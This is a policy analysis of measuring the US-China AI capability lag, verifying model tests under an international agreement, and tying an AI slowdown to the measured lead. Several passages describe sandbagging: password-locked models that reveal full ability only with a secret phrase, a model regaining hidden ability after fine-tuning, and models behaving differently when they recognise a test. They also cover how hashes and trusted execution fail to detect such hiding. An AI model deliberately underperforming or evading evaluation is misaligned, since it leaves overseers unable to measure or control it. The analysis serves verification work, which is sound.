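If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task, that success counts towards the lower bound on its ability, even if it learned the skill through distillation. Distillation matters more for predictions, because a company that depends on the outputs of American models may fall behind if it loses access to them. It also matters when judging how far a score applies to other tasks, since Epoch AI expects distilled models to be more narrowly tuned to particular benchmarks.

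Attempts to stop distillation could distort measurements of American models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies' recommendations allow developers to send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, or to limit how deeply a model reasons for them. The warning signs include round-the-clock use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. A Chinese evaluator running a large benchmark might show similar signs. It could then unknowingly test a deliberately weakened model and underestimate the American lead, even though nobody intended to deceive an evaluator.

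### Models that companies keep back

A comparison of released models can also miss the best American ones. In spring 2026, for example, it would have understated the American lead in cyber capability by leaving out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

The House committees give a later example of the same problem. They report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. They take this as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But each company must have finished its model before announcing or releasing it, so the lag between their internal models could be longer or shorter than five months, depending on which company waited longer.

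Suppose that the lag between released models is eight months. If American companies keep a new level of capability private for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies do so for one month, the real lag is:

8 + 4 − 1 = 11 months

If Chinese companies wait four months and American ones wait one, the real lag is five months. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

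Epoch AI points out that leading developers could in future reserve their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, which would make distillation harder. If American companies released fewer models, their lead over rivals would look smaller when judged by public models, even if their lead in private models had grown.

### Upper bounds when tests become too easy

Even with access to an unreleased model, evaluators might no longer be able to establish what it cannot do, because many benchmarks are close to saturation. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed over 80% of the tasks in METR's collection.

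Anthropic had a similar problem with Opus 4.6, which scored too high on the tests the company had used to rule out a level of dangerous capability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. They may well have been right, but a rival government would have little reason to trust a survey of Anthropic's own employees.

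Harder tests could restore some upper bounds, but they would be expensive to develop. Suppose an evaluator wrote 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and had two people attempt each one to check its difficulty. Those attempts alone would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. New models might master the tasks before they were ready. Evaluators can also study how much a model helps people work, or outside auditors can examine a company's internal information. Both methods need the developer's cooperation, which a rival has no reason to offer for a secret model.

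The remaining evidence is indirect. In testimony in 2025, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, discussed using such evidence to predict the capabilities of unreleased models. Possible signals include chip purchases, electricity use, hiring and unusually fast improvements in a company's products. The absence of these signals can support an upper bound on a rival's capabilities, but only if a stronger model would probably have produced them.

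As an illustration, suppose that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret model well ahead of its public ones. Suppose also that outsiders would have a 90% chance of noticing signs of such a model if it existed, and a 5% chance of seeing misleading signs if it didn't. If they see nothing, the probability that the model exists drops to:

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

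If the rival hides the model so well that outsiders would notice it only 10% of the time, seeing no sign of it lowers the probability that it exists only from 20% to 19%. A company that used the model only for its own research might leave few signs until its next products improved unusually quickly. By then, the outsiders' estimate would have been wrong for months.

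## Testing models under an international agreement

Outsiders cannot reliably put an upper limit on a secret model's capabilities, but a government could agree to let a rival test the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They assume that both governments want the agreement to work but that either might cheat using state resources. One goal they analyse is verifying that tests of a model are authentic. They argue that such tests could calm a race by showing each side that the other is moving slowly, and that tests measure progress more directly than limits on training compute do.

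A test result is useful under an international agreement only if the tested model is the one in use, the test ran as agreed, and the model showed its full ability. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem of verifying the first two conditions nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though the solutions may not work on existing chips. They expect verifying the third to require lengthy scientific research.

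### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer who wanted to look weak could simply submit an older model. The proposed safeguard is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a chip that runs code without letting the machine's owner read or change it. The check would work like this:

1. The chip loads the model and computes a hash of its weights and of the code that runs it. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint, because changing even one weight produces a different hash.
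2. The chip signs the hash with a private key stored inside it, which proves that a genuine chip produced the hash.
3. The chips that run the model for its everyday users sign hashes in the same way.
4. An inspector compares the hashes. If they match, the models are identical, and the inspector has not seen any weights.

This assumes that nobody can extract the key, since anyone who had it could sign a false hash. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough. Nvidia did not design the protection on its H100 chips to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a rival running the data centre would have physical access to the chips. In 2024, the protection worked on only one chip at a time. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each, so the weights alone would need at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Newer chips may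 have removed the one-chip limit. But if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair, Scher and Thiergart think a reliable check could take several years to achieve.

A hash shows only whether two models are identical, and developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart therefore also consider a cryptographically protected record of every change, which could show that the released model is the tested one with a few small changes. But small changes can matter a great deal. In the auditing game, the model Cedar regained most of the ability it had hidden after training on a single worked example.

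Neither check reveals a model that the developer never declared. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run to confirm that it produced the tested weights, but that would not reveal a secret run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that a country is using far more capable models than the one it submitted. Agencies might easily notice some uses in the economy or the armed forces, but they could miss uses in AI research and cyber operations, which may worry a rival most. Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff could help detect those uses. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year because neither needs new technology.

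### Did the test run as agreed?

During a test, the developer wants to keep its model weights secret and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), both sides could approve the test program in advance, and the chip would run only that program. It would output only the result, so the developer would not see the questions and the evaluator would not see the weights. If the hardware isn't secure enough, the two sides could use a data centre they both trust, although they would still need to prove that the right model arrived there. Inspectors could also watch the developer's staff run the test, but they might see more of the code than the developer would like.

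Alternatively, the developer could run the tests and the evaluator could repeat some of them. Suppose a developer reports results on 200 tasks and has falsified ten. If the evaluator reruns 20 tasks, chosen at random after the report, the chance of including at least one false result is 66%. With 40 reruns, the chance is 90%. But this method catches only false reporting, because a model that holds back will probably fail the same tasks again.

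### Why hidden ability survives both checks

A developer could submit a model like the password-locked ones in *AI Sandbagging*, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. It could also give the same weights to its own government, whose engineers know the phrase. The hashes of the two copies would match and the agreed program would run correctly, but the score would be too low because none of the evaluator's prompts would contain the phrase.

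The problem can be written as an inequality. Let S(f, e) be the score of model f when someone runs it with method e, which covers the prompts, tools, token budget and any further training. Then:

S(f, e_test) ≤ max_e S(f, e)

The left side is the test result, and the right side is the best score that any method could get from the model. Matching hashes prove that f is the model in use, and agreed code proves that the evaluator used e_test. Neither shows how far the result falls short of the best possible score, so a low score is still not an upper bound on the model's capability.

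Training the model and examining its internal activity can reduce underperformance on tests, but these methods are hard to combine with code that both sides approve in advance. Evaluators usually choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last, so the two sides would have to keep approving new programs and deciding what the evaluator may see. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre may be better than pre-approved code for this kind of work.

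They also suggest that the rivals could jointly build an AI evaluator, which would train and probe the model and reveal only its conclusion. Both sides would then have to trust the evaluator's abilities and loyalties, which raises much the same problem. Scher and Thiergart concede that proving a test has drawn out enough of a model's ability "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems".

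None of these methods works if the developer refuses to take part. Scher and Thiergart conclude that trusted outside evaluations "will almost certainly require participation, but not necessarily honesty, from the model developers". The developer has to supply the weights, run its service on approved chips and admit inspectors. Secure hardware can then expose a lie about which model the developer submitted, but not whether the developer trained that model to hold back, so honesty still matters for the third condition. Scher and Thiergart also mention stealing the model and testing the copy, which wouldn't require the developer's consent but could hardly be written into a treaty.

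### An imagined exchange between two rivals

In a hypothetical exchange, countries A and B want to compare their best declared models. Each writes 200 tasks in software engineering and mathematics, encrypts them, and sends the other side a hash of the file. The other side can't learn anything about the tasks from the hash but can use it to detect any later change to them. After exchanging these hashes, each country declares its model, also by sending a hash. On the day of the test, the two sides draw lots to choose 100 tasks from each file, and both models attempt all 200 selected tasks.

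The test takes place in a third country, on chips that the two sides pick at random from a larger batch so that neither can tamper with them beforehand. Inspectors from both countries guard the machines. The test program, which both sides have read, decrypts the tasks only inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). It gives each model the same tools and token budget, and outputs only the number of tasks solved from each file. Afterwards, each side reveals 20 of its 100 unused tasks, chosen at random, so that the other can check them for faults. If ten of the 100 unused tasks were faulty, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

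| Author of the tasks | Solved by A's model | Solved by B's model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 74 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 16 points |
| Country B | 62 of 100 | 66 of 100 | −4 points |

Each model wins on the tasks that its own country wrote. A country might have chosen subjects that suit its model, or included the tasks in the model's training data. If this home advantage, h, is the same for both countries, and L is A's lead without it, then:

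L + h = 16
L − h = −4

This gives L = 6 and h = 10, so A leads by six points. With 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, so the lead could be from −3 to 15 points.

Each side also learns a minimum, but not a maximum, for the ability of the other's model, and can check that the tested model matches the one running in the other's declared data centres. If B's model had scored eight points below its true ability on each file, A's true lead would be −2 points instead of 6. The measured home advantage would still be 10, so A would see no reason for suspicion in the table. To look for hidden ability, A would need permission to train B's model, which B might refuse to protect its secrets.

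### What a test gives away

This exchange is designed to release very little information from the machines. The two scores, each a count between 0 and 100, carry about 13 bits in total, while Kimi K3's weights would amount to 11 trillion bits at four bits per parameter, so nobody could smuggle out the weights in the scores. The greater risks are flaws in the chips, inspectors who see too much, and side effects such as the length of the run, which could give clues to a model's size.

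A rival that obtained the test questions could train its model to answer them, or to fail them convincingly, and the evaluator would have to write new ones. Some questions are also dangerous to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national security information.

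The choice of subjects can reveal what a government fears. If A's file contained 50 tasks about attacking undersea cables, B would learn something about A's defences without solving any of the tasks. The imagined exchange leaves out weapons and hacking for this reason, but governments most want to measure those abilities. They would learn little about them from a comparison limited to safer subjects, since a model's lag in cyber skills can differ from its lag overall.

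Bucknall and colleagues also warn that cooperation could help a rival catch up, and that either side could plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in anything they build together. A jointly written test program would be an obvious place to put one. The leading country has more to lose from leaked methods, while the trailing country may worry more about revealing how far behind it is, or that it is closer than it appears.

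The Open Skies Treaty addresses a similar problem between rivals by letting countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own, and the sensors have a resolution agreed in advance, so both sides know how much a flight can reveal. Limiting what a test program may output serves the same purpose. But unlike a missile silo under observation, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

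In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification methods and shared protocols may be similarly suitable for cooperation on AI. Two countries could build a test program together and try to defeat it using a harmless public model, before either had to submit a secret one.

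### Inspecting laboratories and counting chips

Some researchers think an agreement to slow down can work without any of this technology. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, propose that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and could question staff. Choussat and Khoja note that companies already keep most of these records. To find hidden projects, the two countries would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips companies declare, and check satellite images and electricity use.

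Chips are much easier to count than abilities are to measure. But a limit on computing alone would not stop capabilities from improving, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and Thiergart call this a core difficulty of verification, along with the possibility of spreading one large training run across many smaller sites. They suggest that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together.

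Choussat and Khoja's proposal also uses capability tests. One proposed rule would limit post-training, the later stages in which a developer improves a model's skills, and inspectors would enforce it partly by measuring how much more capable the model became. If the rule allowed a gain of ten points and a model rose from 50 to 65, its developer could appear to comply by making the finished model score 60. A limit on computing therefore avoids the problem of underperformance only if no rule in the agreement depends on a test score.

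Inspections would be more likely than a sealed test to expose a dishonest developer, because inspectors could search the developer's training data, messages and internal test results. These searches would help less if a model held back on tests without its developer's knowledge.

Inspections would require companies to reveal secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage, so inspections would make little difference. This is the least convincing part of their case, because occasional leaks reveal less than permanent access to a company's code. The US government also already objects to Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models. Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that their plan depends on political will. They compare it to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each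 other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads is closer to counting chips than to finding out what a model can do.

### Talks and testing bodies in 2026

Governments already cooperate on testing, but mostly with their allies. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and they evaluated OpenAI's o1 together before its release. A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice, according to AISI. China was not a founding member. Shared practice could help rivals agree on test code, but it gives no country a right to test another's models.

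The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions testing.

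In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports this aim. Exchanging methods would be a modest start and less risky than submitting models. But it could also teach each side how the other looks for hidden ability, which would help a developer who wanted to avoid detection.

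The incident channel is closer to existing practice, but both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

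Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, days after Washington tightened its technology controls. Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November.

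Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who would work inside the companies. Depending on the terms, these evaluators could see much of what Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to see. But the pledges do not bind Chinese developers, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an evaluator's findings about an American model unless it had helped choose the evaluator.

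## Tying the pace of AI development to the measured lead

A country that slows its AI development risks losing its lead unless an agreement lets rivals check each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts this constraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI and safety work can't keep up. He also cites the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

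The plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. On the second step, Qian quotes the statement that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Amodei argues that if American companies slowed by more than this lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

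This makes an estimate of the lag a limit on policy. Few governments would agree to use up their whole lead, so a practical rule would also need a reserve:

permitted slowdown = measured lead − reserve

Epoch AI puts the average US lead over Chinese models at seven months. If the United States kept three months in reserve, the rule would let it slow down by four months in total, not four months each year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. With the same reserve, the rule would permit that only if the lead were 15 to 27 months. He also wants to widen the lead, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

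In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again rejected a full pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei called this a long delay, since American companies lead their Chinese rivals by six to 12 months at best. If American companies kept three months of that lead in reserve, they could slow down by three to nine months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and so cannot confirm the delay.

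### Objections to the proposal

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but the US and Chinese governments attacked it or its aims. Donald Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as a Cold War tactic for holding China back (TRT Haber, *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*). Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

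Qian found no clear answer in Washington to how large a lead would be enough, but infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view, the reserve in the rule has no fixed size. If Washington wanted a reserve of three months when it led by seven, but eight months when it led by 12, the larger lead would not allow a longer slowdown.

She calls the problem more psychological than technical, because people judge the Chinese threat by much more than model capabilities. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although its AI companies are short of advanced chips, not power. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) shows how quickly perceptions can change. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, but by 22 July 2026, after new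 models from Moonshot and Alibaba, it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. With three months kept in reserve, a three-year lead would permit a slowdown of 33 months, while a lead of weeks would permit none.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead refers to. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier on Moonshot's own coding tests but far behind it on hacking, so a rule based on coding would have permitted much less slowdown than one based on hacking.

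Another disputed assumption is that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save effort by riding behind a leader. The companies train on American models' outputs, copy methods that American companies have proven, and buy specialised training data later at lower prices. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages, instead of six to seven. If the leader slows, the follower has less to copy. Suppose, then, that each month of slowdown shortened the lead by only half a month. Four spare months of lead would allow eight months of slowdown. The half-month figure is a guess, and the true figure depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying.

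Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect, because a rival could erase it overnight by stealing a model. He thinks the American advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one, is more important. He estimates that a leading American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a leading Chinese one if their models were equally capable, and concludes that the United States could use some of its lead to work on security and safety.

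### Why near parity might be safer

Under Amodei's limit, a country with no lead can't slow down by itself. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that rivals have the most reason to stop racing when they are nearly level. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to run, might sensibly race. If both start level, they should agree to cancel the race.

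The argument depends on the chance of winning. Let p be a country's chance of winning the race, W the value of winning and D the damage from losing, both compared with a truce. Racing is worthwhile on average only if:

pW > (1 − p)D

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country does better by racing than by agreeing to a truce only if p, its chance of winning, is above 75%. At parity, p is 50% for both countries, so both do better with a truce. A country that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning would rather race.

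These two positions are compatible, because Amodei's limit applies to a country that slows down alone, while Goldstein and Salib discuss a joint agreement. But the positions have opposite implications for chip controls, because a wider lead gives the leader more room to slow down by itself and less reason to accept a truce.

A two-rival model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, also casts doubt on chip controls. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. This result comes from assumed payoffs rather than evidence about Beijing, but it suggests that sharing information about accidents could be useful.

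### The Institute for Progress's conditions

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would base the decision to slow down on danger instead of the size of the lead. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. Overall progress could still be faster than it is today.

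For now, IFP recommends only preparatory measures. They should:

- Focus on serious and irreversible harms.
- Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- Have benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
- Avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.
- Avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

Its 23 recommendations include better intelligence on foreign AI, work on verification technology and an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI. IFP also wants to extend the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks.

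Thresholds could determine when to slow down, but a government would still want to know how much slowdown it could afford.

### What each side gains by hiding ability

Hidden ability changes a lead in months just as it changes one in test points. If country A's true lead over country B is L, and they hide h_A and h_B months of progress, the measured lead is L + h_B − h_A. With a reserve of R months, the rule permits A to slow down by:

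L + h_B − h_A − R

If A slows by the full amount, and each month of slowdown costs it a month of lead, its true remaining lead is:

R + h_A − h_B

Each month of progress that B hides therefore makes A slow down by an extra month. If A hides nothing, B ends up ahead whenever it has hidden more than A's reserve. So the reserve has to cover the most that B could plausibly hide, as well as ordinary measurement error.

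The leader gains by hiding its ability, because a smaller measured lead means it has to slow down less. The lead may be understated even if nobody intends to deceive. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. If the official estimate left out those two months, a true lead of nine months would be measured as seven, and the United States would slow down by four months instead of six. American companies could also appear to slow down by delaying releases while they developed new models at full speed.

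A company in either country that looked weak overall would lose customers. It would lose fewer by hiding skills that few customers pay for, such as designing AI experiments. Those skills matter most for a rule about AI that builds its own successors.

### When it is better to look strong

Looking weak helps the follower only if the leader responds by slowing down. Goldstein and Salib describe a race with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. A leader that believes in momentum would race harder if its rival looked weak. The follower would then do better to look strong, especially if it wanted a truce, since the leader is more likely to accept one when it isn't sure of winning.

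The leader may also benefit from exaggerating its lead if it wants to persuade its own public that it can slow down without falling behind. But exaggerating the lead could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country that expects its rival to leap ahead might start a war before that happens.

A follower therefore needs to predict the leader's policy before deciding how capable to appear. Trump opposes a slowdown, so a Chinese developer who hid ability in autumn 2026 to make the United States slow down would probably have gained nothing. Chinese developers would have a reason to hide ability if the United States adopted the rule.

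### Four months, one month or six

Suppose the estimated American lead is seven months, with an interval of four to nine months, and the government wants to keep three months in reserve. It could then slow development by four months (7 − 3) under the central estimate, one month (4 − 3) at the low end, and six months (9 − 3) at the high end.

The table shows how much of the lead would remain after each slowdown. In one case, the follower has hidden 2.4 months of progress, equivalent to three points on Epoch AI's index, so the measured lead is seven months but the true lead is 4.6.

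| Slowdown | True lead of 4 months | True lead of 4.6 months (follower hid 2.4) | True lead of 7 months | True lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 3.6 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 months | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 months | −2 | −1.4 | 1 | 3 |

If the follower had hidden 2.4 months, a government that trusted the central estimate and slowed by four months would have just over two weeks of lead left, and slowing by six months would put it behind. Slowing by one month would preserve the reserve even then, but if the follower had been honest, the government would have given up three months it could have used for safety work.

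Deception can also add to ordinary error. If the follower hid 2.4 months of progress and the estimate of the lead was also three months too high by accident, the true lead would be 1.6 months, and a one-month slowdown would reduce it to 0.6 months.

### The cost of slowing too much or too little

The best choice depends on whether it is worse to slow down for longer than the true lead permits or to leave some of the permitted time unused. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the true lead is four months, a 50% chance that it is seven and a 25% chance that it is nine. Each excess month does a set amount of harm, as does each unused month, but the two amounts can differ. The table gives the average harm from each choice, with the less harmful mistake counted as one unit a month.

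| Slowdown | Both mistakes equally costly | Slowing too much is five times as costly | Slowing too little is five times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.75 | 2.75 | 13.75 |
| 4 months | 1.25 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| 6 months | 2.25 | 11.25 | 2.25 |

The best choice is four months if slowing too much and slowing too little are equally bad, one month if slowing too much is five times as bad, and six months if slowing too little is five times as bad. The best choice stops being four months once one mistake is more than three times as bad as the other. People who agree about the measured lead can therefore still disagree about how much to slow down.

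People most worried about slowing too little can cite Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. But it also lists downsides, including losing ground to authoritarian regimes and a political backlash with no gain in safety.

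The harm from slowing down too much depends largely on whether a country can recover a lost lead. If Parrack is right that an American company level with its rival could do research 1.9 times as fast, it would gain 0.9 months of progress on the rival every month and rebuild a three-month lead in about 3.3 months. Slowing too much would then be a fairly minor mistake. The recovery would take longer if the rival kept copying American advances, and might never happen if the rival had moved ahead and leaders tend to pull further ahead.

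The leader could also slow down one month at a time and measure the lead again after each step. New measurements would help correct accidental errors, but not deception by a follower who always hid the same 2.4 months. The measured lead would fall from seven months to six, then five, just as it would with an honest follower. When it reached three, the leader would stop, believing its reserve was intact, but its true lead would be 0.6 months.
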